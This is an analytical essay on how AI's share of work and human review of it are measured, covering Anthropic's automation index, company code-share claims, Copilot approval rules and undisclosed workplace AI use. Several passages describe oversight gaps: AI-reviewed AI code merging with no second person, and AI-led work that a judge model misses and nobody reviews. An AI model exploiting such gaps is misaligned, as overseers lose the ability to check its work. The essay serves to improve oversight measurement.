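The same rewrite can change the model's recorded share by different amounts depending on whether the record tracks words or lines. Suppose the river report is stored as 100 lines of 10 words. If the manager rewrites 30 complete lines, 70% of the words and 70% of the lines are still the model's. If she changes 3 words in every line, 70% of the words are still the model's but none of the lines are, because a line-based history credits each line to the last person who changed it. Programmers usually look up who wrote a line of code this way, so a developer who runs a program that re-indents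 a file can become the apparent author of every line in it. Programmers can set the lookup tool to ignore changes in spacing or skip particular commits, but they have to know which commits to skip. Companies' claims about the share of their code that AI wrote depend on choices like these.

### Scales of automation

Some researchers replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates how far current AI automates each of more than sixty tasks in AI research and development. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs and their tasks. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, wanted something similar but more detailed for AI companies, so that forecasters could track the automation of research directly.

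| Level | Name | What the AI and the person do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | The AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | The AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking things up, but the work is done as before |
| 2 | Assists | The AI speeds up parts of the task, while the person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | The AI does large chunks under close direction, and the person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
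| 4 | Leads | The AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | The AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The river report would be at level 3 if the outline was detailed and level 4 if the outline was five headings. Epoch AI's staff chose the ratings themselves and call the exercise "quite subjective".

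The scale is useful for tracking automation but awkward for measuring review, because the definitions of its levels include human review. A task is at level 2 if a model speeds up parts of it and a person checks all the results. If the person stops checking, the task no longer fits level 2, even though the model is doing the same work. A company also can't treat a rating of "leads" as evidence that a person approved the output, because the rater may have assumed that somebody did.

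Pistillo and colleagues use the scale but also separate three things that companies hand over to AI: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Rating each one separately would avoid the problem. The river report might then be rated as mostly AI work, with a human reviewing it and a human deciding on the premium.

Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index on Epoch AI's scale. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, and more than 90% of all the work was at "collaborates" or higher. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude's share was below 1% in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives a figure of 1% for March.

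Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the rise to 26% that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI. The index alone doesn't support this, because a person still approves the output at level 4. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that people still make the most consequential decisions.

If Anthropic calculated review coverage from the index, the denominator would depend on the level it chose. It would include 26% of the total if Anthropic counted only work that Claude leads, and more than 90% if it also counted "collaborates".

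### When an AI model does the rating

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. Anthropic then had a separate Claude model judge the level of automation, instead of asking staff to rate every task.

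A judge's mistakes can push the result up or down. Let the detection rate be the share of AI-led work that the judge recognises, and let the false alarm rate be the share of other work that it wrongly labels as AI-led. Then

Measured share = (true share × detection rate) + ((1 − true share) × false alarm rate)

Solving for the true share gives

True share = (measured share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

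If the judge detects 80% of AI-led work and has a false alarm rate of 10%, a measured share of 26% implies a true share of 23%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the true share would be 32%.

A judge with a 10% false alarm rate would have rated about 10% of February's tasks as led by Claude even if Claude had led none, but the measured share was below 1%. If the judge was equally accurate in both months, false alarms can't explain much of the increase. However, a judge is most likely to confuse "collaborates" with "leads", and February may have had far fewer borderline tasks.

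Even a perfect judge could overestimate the AI's share, because an agent's work leaves logs, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk may leave nothing for Claude to find. Using one Claude model to investigate and another to judge doesn't remove this problem if the judge relies on what the investigating model found. The two models may also misread the same message in the same way.

People are not obviously better at this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. METR judged the results weak evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty METR had previously found in getting calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

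The judge's rating also determines which work people are supposed to check, and so affects review coverage. Suppose Claude leads 325 tasks, but the judge recognises only 260 of them and never mistakes other tasks for Claude-led ones. If people review 52 of the 260 and none of the others, the company would report coverage of 20% when the true figure is 16%. Nobody would look for the missing 65 tasks, because they would not be recorded as AI work.

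According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, outside verification would need a shared method and validation of the judge by third parties or other companies' models. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators with about as much access to its data and systems as its own risk assessment teams have. To check the judge, these evaluators could draw a random sample of tasks, including some that the judge rated low, and question the people who worked on them before looking at the judge's ratings.

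### Whether the person who gave the instructions can be the reviewer

The manager who edited the river report might reasonably say she has reviewed it. She knows what she asked for, and she almost certainly read the 300 words she rewrote. The kernel developers also expect the person who used the AI to review its code. But she wants to get the report finished, and if her outline assumed the wrong flood zone, the draft would follow the outline and she would probably see nothing wrong.

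A developer can ask Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, to write a change and open a pull request. The developer may approve that pull request, but if the repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count hers, so someone else must approve it too. While the feature was in preview, GitHub did not let developers approve pull requests that they had started by assigning a task to Copilot.

GitHub in effect treats the person who gave the instructions as an author. That seems right for a rule meant to ensure an independent check, because she is badly placed to notice mistakes in her own request. Her review still has some value, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells her to check the pull request thoroughly before merging.

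Since September 2026, Copilot's review can count as a required approval, though GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this is off by default. Where a repository turns it on, Copilot's approval can count even though approval from the developer who requested the change does not. If the repository requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's review of Copilot's code, the change could be merged without a second person opening it, and a coverage figure based on required approvals would still include it.

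In the manager's department, whether self-review counts matters more than most of the attribution rules. Colleagues read 13 of the 40 reports above the 50% threshold, or 33%. If managers also count as reviewers of the 30 drafts they edited, the total rises to 31, or 78%. The department could report 33% as independent review and 78% as review by anyone, provided the managers read each draft in full. Rewriting 300 words doesn't show that the manager read the other 700.

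Her edits can also improve the department's figures twice, because they count as evidence of review and cut the AI's share of the report from 100% to 70%. Under an 80% threshold, the report then leaves the population, and nobody has to review the 700 words she left alone. Under the origin rule, the 300 AI words she certainly read drop out of the count, while the 700 she may have skimmed stay in. The department could avoid both effects by applying the attribution rule to the draft as the model delivered it. The denominator would then contain all 1,000 words, of which the manager demonstrably read at least 300.

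### Credit for mathematical proofs

A paper's list of authors is meant to give credit, not to record AI use. Suppose AI models find three mathematical proofs in much the same way. One paper names a mathematician as its author, another names a company and the third names the model. Someone who used the lists of authors to identify AI work would leave the mathematician's paper out of the population, and so wouldn't ask whether anyone else had checked the proof.

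There are good reasons to credit only people, who can answer for mistakes and whose careers depend on recognition, but those reasons don't affect how much checking a proof needs. The Linux developers already use one line to name the person who takes responsibility and another to disclose the use of AI. A mathematics journal could similarly list only human authors and add a note on which steps a model proved and who checked them.

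## What is counted in claims about the share of code written by AI

Software companies often announce what percentage of their code AI writes. The percentage depends on which code the company counts and on its rule for attributing code, such as crediting each line to whoever produced it, but companies rarely explain either in their announcements.

Calculating the share of AI-written code that people review requires knowing how much code AI wrote. Suppose a company merges 1 million lines in a month, and its engineers review 400,000 lines that AI wrote. They reviewed half of the AI-written code if AI wrote 80% of the merged lines, but 80% of it if AI wrote 50%.

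### Google and Microsoft

In 2024, Google's researchers defined the share of code written by AI as the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the total of those characters and the ones the programmers typed. The result was 50%. By this definition, a programmer who types "tot" and accepts the suggestion "al_price" has let AI write 8 of 11 characters, or 73%. The formula works well for autocomplete, but its numerator and denominator both exclude code that she pastes from a chat window or that an agent writes outside her editor.

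In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. AI's share is unlikely to have halved in a few months, so he was probably using a different measure.

By April 2026, Google said that 75% of its new code was written by AI and "approved by engineers". The phrase suggests that Google leaves out drafts its engineers rejected, but whether it counts characters, lines or whole changes is unclear.

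Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated in April 2025 that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Taken literally, the total includes decades of old code. A company with 100 million lines of older code would need AI to add 25 million more before AI's share reached 20%, so he may have meant new code. "Software" could also include conventional code generators, which fill in templates without AI.

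### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed definition of the recent figures. In May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic defines this in a footnote as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It also explains there that its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. TechSpot reported that Krishna Rao, the finance chief, was one of the executives who gave the higher figure.

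Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative. Its software fails to recognise some of Claude's lines, and conventional programs generated some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude. Suppose that of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, a conventional generator produced 12 and people typed 8. Claude's share is 80% of all the lines but 91% of the 88 that either Claude or a person wrote.

Anthropic's output figures also suggest that people typed much less than 20% of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024, when Claude wrote very little of it. Typing 20% of that would mean typing 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024, which few engineers could do while also directing Claude.

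The newest figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which the company amended on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In the amended version, the company states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). "Contributions" could mean lines or commits, and might include scripts that the 80% figure left out. Some of the rise since May could therefore come from a change of definition.

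The prospectus also puts the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average. A quarter earlier, Anthropic's figure was eight times. Engineers' output may have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, or the two figures may measure different things. For example, if nine engineers in a team of ten each produce 8 times as much code as before and the tenth runs a fleet of agents that produces 380 times as much, the typical engineer's output has risen 8-fold and the average 45-fold.

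People who repeat the figures tend to leave out the definitions. The Decoder put "over 90%" in the headline of an article about the 80% figure. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that AI creates 80% of the code Anthropic "generates", which would include code that nobody merges. The Next Web wrote in its headline that Claude writes 80% of "its own code", although the figure covers all of the company's production code.

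Some claims cover only one person. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code. Cherny built Claude Code, so he is probably not a typical user of it.

### Surveys of developers

Some software companies, including DX and JetBrains, ask developers to estimate the share of code written by AI. For the first quarter of 2026, DX asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports an average answer of 27.4%, up from 22% in the previous quarter. Among developers who used AI every day, the average rose from 24.1% to 30.8%.

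For the second quarter, DX reported an average share of 51.9% from more than 400 companies. It now defined AI-written code as code that AI generates "without major human rewrites". DX interprets the answers as the share of coding work that developers hand over to AI rather than the share of lines, because it assumes developers remember how often they ask AI for help better than how much code it returns. It also warns that developers may overstate their use of AI if they think their employer rewards it, and may undercount the work of agents that run on their own.

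The average of developers' estimates of how much of their own code AI wrote can differ greatly from the share of the team's lines that AI wrote. Suppose one developer merges 10,000 lines, 90% of them written by AI, and nine colleagues merge 500 lines each, 20% of them written by AI. If everyone estimates correctly, the average estimate is 27%, but AI wrote 9,900 of the team's 14,500 lines, or 68%.

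| Claim | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 50% | Characters accepted from AI suggestions | Accepted plus typed characters | Published 2024 | Editor records |
| Google, 75% | AI-generated code that engineers approved | New code | Published April 2026 | Company statement |
| Microsoft, 20% to 30% | Code "written by software" | Code in its repositories | April 2025 | Chief executive's estimate |
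| Anthropic, more than 80% | Lines attributed to Claude | Lines merged to production | May 2026 | Attribution software |
| Anthropic's leaders, 90% or more | Claude's code, including scripts and experiments | All such code | Before the May 2026 figure | Public estimates |
| Anthropic's prospectus, more than 90% | Contributions written by Claude | All contributions to its code | September 2026 | Company filing, reported by Europa Press |
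| Reock, 27.4% | Merged code that developers believe AI wrote | Their merged code | First quarter of 2026 | Survey, average of answers |
| DX, 51.9% | Code from AI without major rewrites | Developers' code | Second quarter of 2026 | Survey, average of answers within each company |

### The 90% prediction

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He expected that programmers would still specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

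The six months ended in September, when Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Several news articles reported only the "absolutely true" statement.

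In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but about 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than 50% if the count included any code that was at all useful, such as a script that somebody ran once.

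Greenblatt judged the prediction by code that employees commit to shared repositories, leaving out one-off scripts and anything that models generate as training material. He concluded that the prediction had not come true by that standard. He based his estimates on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so the 50% isn't a measurement. But Amodei's answer to Benioff supports his conclusion, since a share that reaches 90% only on some teams is almost certainly lower for the whole company.

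If Amodei meant all professional programmers, he was much further off. In DX's survey for the last quarter of 2025, developers attributed an average of 22% of their merged code to AI.

Greenblatt expected AI's share of merged code at Anthropic to reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's prediction. Claude's share of merged lines was above 80% after 14 months, and its share of contributions was above 90% after 18 months. If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic probably passed 90% in the summer of 2026, about a year later than Amodei predicted and slightly later than Greenblatt expected. If lines from conventional code generators don't count, it may have passed 90% by May.

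The most recent company-wide figure, as of early December 2026, is "more than 90% of contributions in September". Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document with an exact definition, because he put little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks on a subject where the company gains from seeming to progress quickly. A prospectus is formal, and a company can be sued over false statements in one, but Anthropic's clearest definition is still in the May footnote, which describes the older figure.

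### One team's code, counted six ways

Suppose a team's programmers type 320,000 characters in a quarter and accept 80,000 from autocomplete. At 40 characters a line, that is 8,000 typed lines and 2,000 from autocomplete, all of which they commit and merge.

They also use an agent, which writes 40,000 lines that they commit. They merge 20,000 of these and abandon the rest. The agent writes another 50,000 lines in scripts that it runs once and never commits. Ninety days after the quarter ends, 11,000 of the merged AI lines and 7,000 of the typed lines are still in the code base, alongside 482,000 older lines that people wrote.

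| What the team counts | Written by AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed or accepted in the editor | 80,000 characters | 400,000 characters | 20% |
| All lines, including one-off scripts | 92,000 lines | 100,000 lines | 92% |
| Committed lines | 42,000 lines | 50,000 lines | 84% |
| Merged lines | 22,000 lines | 30,000 lines | 73% |
| Merged lines that survive 90 days | 11,000 lines | 18,000 lines | 61% |
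| Whole code base | 11,000 lines | 500,000 lines | 2.2% |

The count of characters is low because it leaves out the agent. The count for the whole code base is low because there is far more old code than code from a single quarter, and it would stay low for years even if the team stopped typing code altogether.

The share of surviving lines is lower than the share of merged lines only because this team deletes half of its AI lines and an eighth of its typed lines. If it deleted both at the same rate, both shares would be 73%. Anthropic's study of its own employees found no difference in how often people later removed AI and typed code, so the gap could well be smaller in practice.

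A share of written lines doesn't count the code that programmers delete. Simon Willison (2025) quotes Cherny's account of 30 days in which Claude wrote all of his code and he merged 259 pull requests, which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. The code base grew by only 2,000 lines, but a colleague reading the added lines at 200 an hour would need 200 hours, more than a month of full-time work. Checking the deletions as well would take almost twice as long.

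### More code and more software

A high AI share doesn't mean that a company produces much more code. If a team used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 130, of which AI writes 117, the AI share is 90% but the team's output has risen by only 30%. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured code and finished software separately. Their data came from Jellyfish, whose customers use its software to track their engineering teams. The data covered 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

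The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes in output at firms that had adopted a tool with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. This isolates the tool's effect if output in both groups would otherwise have changed similarly. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because the timing of adoption often depended on how long a firm's legal and security checks took. The assumption could still fail if, for example, firms bought agents just as they were starting big projects.

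After firms adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. AI assistants, which mostly suggest code as someone types, had smaller effects. With them, developers added 12% more lines, made 9% more commits and opened 5% more pull requests, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. Firms resolve a task once its code is in use. They also counted completed "epics" (whole projects or features). Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. If lines of code rose by 30% and resolved tasks by at most 12%, lines of code per resolved task rose by at least 16%.

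Chen and Stratton checked whether tasks had become bigger by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. They found no evidence that the average had changed.

Their explanation is a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Bodkin and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer comments per line in AI developers' open-source projects, so reviewers at Jellyfish's customers may be taking longer in order to keep up their standards. The 30% is also an average over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the agent, and the data end before the strongest current models came out.

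Anthropic's own figures have a similar gap. While its engineers were merging eight times as much code, Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its AI research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to news carried by the trading platform Webull. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude had increased their output about fourfold. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

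Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold increase in code would imply if each line were as useful and concise as before 2025. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If Anthropic is right that research is less than twice as fast, the most likely explanation is that the average line is now worth less, although Kwa's models could also be wrong.

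Greenblatt had guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, and said a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising. Anthropic reports that people now use Claude for work they would not otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. Some of this work is clearly valuable, such as the more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. But a company can merge a great deal of such code without finishing its main projects much sooner.

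### When a crude figure still shows a trend

One defence of these percentages is that a crude measure can still show change if people apply it the same way each time. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high will still correctly show a five-kilo loss. Greenblatt accepts part of this argument. He thinks the share of merged lines may be worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the overall gain in speed.

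Changes in the reported share of code written by AI reflect real changes if the definition, the group of people and the error rate stay the same. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's merged lines in two successive quarters, but the company's software recognises 70% of those lines in the first quarter and 90% in the second. The reported share rises from 56% to 72%, although only the software has changed.

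Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025, and above 80% fifteen months later. That rise is too large for any plausible error in attribution to explain. The rise from 80% to 90% between May and September is much less certain, because the definition may have changed.

DX used the same survey method in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so the rise from 22% to 27.4% is probably a real change in what developers believed. The figure nearly doubled in the second quarter, rising 24.5 percentage points, but DX also described the question and the sample differently. AI use probably did grow quickly that spring, but it would be unwise to attribute the whole increase to that growth.

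A share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. At Anthropic's stated minimums, the average engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 was 8 times its 2024 level, and Claude wrote 80% of it, or 6.4 times the 2024 output. In the third quarter, output was 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote 90% of it, or 40.5 times. Claude's share rose by only 10 percentage points, while the volume of its code, which reviewers have to read, rose more than sixfold. Even if some of that increase comes from a change in how Anthropic counts, the share alone would not have shown it.

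Anthropic seems to have moved away from code as its main public measure of automation. In September it proposed measuring the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The first measurement produced the figure of more than 90% for work at "collaborates" or higher, which is easy to confuse with the 90% for code. The "collaborates" figure covers research as well as programming and includes tasks where people made all the decisions.

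### Why the share is a poor denominator for review

If a company knows that AI wrote 80% of its merged lines, it can use those lines as the denominator for the share of merged AI code that people have reviewed. That share doesn't cover the AI's work as a whole, because most of what an agent does never becomes merged code.

Some of the work these counts miss is code that was run and then deleted, such as a script an agent writes to test an idea on real customer data. Agents also run commands, and one command can erase a database without adding a line to any repository. Changing a setting through a web page, such as who can read a folder, may involve no code at all. The counts also leave out experiments, though a badly designed one can lead a company to train its next model in the wrong way. Removing a security check from a program changes its behaviour without adding any code.

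In the team with the six different shares, suppose people carefully read 11,000 of the 22,000 merged AI lines and nothing else. They have reviewed 50% of merged AI lines, 26% of committed AI lines and 12% of all the lines the AI wrote. None of these percentages includes commands or settings changes.

The word "approved" adds little information about review. If Google requires an engineer's approval before merging and counts only merged code, then engineers have by definition approved all the AI code in its figure. To learn about the review itself, an outsider would need to know what the engineers did before approving the code and how often they refused.

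Automated review makes the word even vaguer. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is a useful safeguard. But if an engineer approves a change mainly because the tool found nothing, the two-thirds of such bugs that it misses could be merged with human approval.

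A better denominator for review would start from the agents' logs, which can include scripts, commands and settings as well as code. A team could then report, for example, that people had read half of the merged AI lines but none of the 50,000 lines of scripts, each of which ran once and could have done damage.

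## AI use that nobody discloses

An agent's logs cover only the AI work that a company knows about. If a claims handler at the insurer pastes a customer's email into a chatbot on her phone and sends the chatbot's reply as her own, no log at the insurer shows that she used it. Completeness tests wouldn't find it either, because the mail server records who sent the reply but not whether a chatbot drafted it.

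The insurer can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. A coverage figure for "every settlement letter our claims agent sent" is correct even if the handler also uses AI on her phone without disclosing it. Undisclosed use matters when a company claims to know how much of all its AI work people have inspected.

### The hidden share

The hidden share, h, is the fraction of all AI-produced work that is missing from the recorded population because nobody disclosed the use of AI. If A is the total number of units of AI work, the company has a record of A × (1 − h) of them. Let c be the coverage it reports. People have then inspected c × A × (1 − h) units. If nobody inspected any of the hidden work, dividing by A gives

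True coverage = c × (1 − h)

Suppose a company's staff produce 1,000 reports with AI but disclose the AI use for only 600, and colleagues inspect 480 of those 600. The company reports 80% coverage. But AI use is undisclosed in 40% of the 1,000 reports, so true coverage is 80% × 0.6 = 48%.

The assumption that nobody inspected the hidden work is often wrong. A manager who reads everything her team writes will read the hidden reports too, believing that people wrote them. If people inspected a share g of the hidden work, then

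True coverage = c × (1 − h) + g × h

Setting g to 1 gives the upper bound, 48% + 40% = 88%, so true coverage is between 48% and 88%. The reported 80% would be correct if colleagues inspected hidden and recorded reports at the same rate.

However, someone who thinks a colleague wrote a report may check it for the wrong mistakes. She might trust a reference that a model invented because she assumes the colleague looked it up. A company that requires reviewers to know they are looking at AI work should use the lower bound.

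### How many people conceal their use

The largest survey on the subject is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The best source for 2026 is probably Deloitte's survey of 25,000 UK workers (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026; Telecompaper, *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*). Two commercial surveys from the same summer are reported in Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) and The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*.

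| Reported by | Who answered, and when | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | They had avoided revealing AI use or presented AI content as their own | 57% |
| Telecompaper | UK workers, May to June 2026 | They use AI without their employer knowing | Almost a third |
| Claims Journal | The same UK workers | They had used a tool that their employer has banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
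| Udinmwen | Office workers, published June 2026 | They had secretly used banned AI tools | Two thirds |
| The Next Web | 7,200 adults in Europe and the Americas, published July 2026 | They would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name | 46% |

Differences in wording explain some of the spread. The 46% is a prediction about what people would do, and 54% of the same respondents thought others should disclose. The 57% includes people who had concealed AI use only rarely, though about four in ten said they did so at least sometimes. According to TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’*, "nearly a third" is a share of AI users. Since 63% of the UK workers had used AI at work, that would be about 20% of all workers. The gap between 10% and two thirds for banned tools is harder to explain, but Deloitte's sample is large and isn't limited to offices, so its figure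 is probably the better guide to a whole workforce.

None of these percentages can be used as h, because they are shares of people and h is a share of work. Suppose 100 employees each produce 50 pieces of AI work a month, and 57 of them conceal some of it. If those 57 hide one piece in ten, h is 5.7%, and reported coverage of 80% falls to 75% at worst. If they hide everything, h is 57%, and coverage could be as low as 34%.

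The security firm Cyberhaven tracks data movements at hundreds of companies, so it doesn't have to rely on employees to report their own AI use. According to Claims Journal, it found that a third of employees accessed AI through personal accounts. That figure also counts people. An employer may have no evidence if someone uses a chatbot on her own phone.

### Why people conceal it, and why some exaggerate

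People who admit to using AI are often judged more harshly for it. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosure consistently lowered trust in the person disclosing. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports a spring 2026 experiment in which 961 American office workers all evaluated the same email. Atlassian concluded that workers who are honest about using AI risk being labelled lazy, and that keeping quiet is a rational response.

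Some workers could lose their jobs as well as their reputation. In Deloitte's UK survey, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff who had broken the force's rules on AI and used personal accounts to get around its blocks. Others may not realise there is anything to disclose. In the Melbourne survey, 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

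Surveys probably underestimate concealment. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but its researchers caution that respondents may have under-reported behaviour that makes them look bad.

Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees also overstate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. A worker under this pressure might label a report AI-assisted when she wrote nearly all of it herself, which adds human work to the population counted as AI work.

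The two errors need not cancel out. Suppose 100 of the 600 recorded reports were really human work and colleagues inspected all 100. That leaves 500 recorded reports in the population, and colleagues inspected 380 of them. Adding the 400 hidden reports brings the population to 900, so the lower bound on coverage is 380 out of 900, or 42%, instead of 48%.

### Disclosed and detected use in scientific papers

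Researchers can also compare how many people disclose AI use with how much AI text a statistical method detects. He and Bu (2025) did this for scientific papers in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. About 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that in that quarter, about 40 papers showed statistical evidence of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

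Taken at face value, this ratio means a hidden share of 97.5%. Even if every disclosed paper had been inspected, the lower bound on coverage would be only 2.5%. The upper bound is close to 100%, because the papers appeared in journals, which normally have other scientists review papers before publication. Those reviewers mostly didn't know that AI had helped to write the papers.

The ratio is rough because He and Bu divided an estimated proportion of AI content by a proportion of papers, which are different units. If AI text is spread thinly over many papers, the share of papers containing some could be much higher than the share of content. But their method can also misclassify formulaic writing or the style of non-native English speakers as AI text, and it can't distinguish polishing grammar from writing whole passages.

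They also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments, although a few journals ask for them in a cover letter or submission form. EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, let authors disclose AI use either in the paper or on a checklist, and *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) searched both. Searching only the papers would have counted authors who disclosed only on the checklist as concealing their use.

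### AI-written code on GitHub

The best-known estimate for code comes from *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Science*, 2026). They ran a classifier on more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions (blocks of code that each do one specific task) in the United States.

The preprint *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) explains how the researchers trained a classifier to detect AI-written code. They collected human-written functions, many from 2018, before AI coding tools were available. One language model described what each function did, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned to tell the originals from the rewrites. Given one of each from a test set, it would rate the rewrite as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

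This method doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, so a company could use it to estimate its own hidden share:

h = 1 − (recorded AI share ÷ estimated true AI share)

If developers' tags attribute 12% of a company's functions to AI and the classifier's corrected estimate is 30%, then h, the undisclosed share of AI-written functions, is 60%. Both percentages must use the same unit, so a classifier's estimate for functions can't be compared with a figure from tags on whole commits.

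### Correcting the detector's errors

The correction for the errors of Anthropic's AI judge also works for a detector, and Daniotti and colleagues used it. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen formula, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, which Epitools, an online calculator, cites. They usually write it in terms of sensitivity, the share of AI work that the detector flags, and specificity, the share of human work that it correctly leaves alone:

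True share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The blog Entropic Thoughts describes a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.73. Suppose it flags 400 of 1,000 texts, an apparent share of 40%. The formula gives

(0.40 + 0.73 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.73 − 1) = 0.13 ÷ 0.53 = 0.245

So AI wrote about 245 of the texts, and people wrote more than half of the ones the classifier flagged. The formula corrects the total but can't identify which flags are wrong, so it would be unfair to accuse an individual employee on this evidence.

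The correction fails if the detector's error rates change and nobody measures them again. Suppose that a year later AI writes 40% of the texts, but newer models write more like people and the classifier detects only half of their output. It flags 36.2% of all texts (half of the AI texts and 27% of the human ones). With the old error rates, the formula gives 17%, so the corrected estimate has fallen even though AI's true share has risen from about 25% to 40%.

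If this classifier flagged only 20% of texts, the formula would give −13%, which is obviously wrong. Epitools explains that such a result is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A wrong estimate of 17% is harder to notice because it looks plausible.

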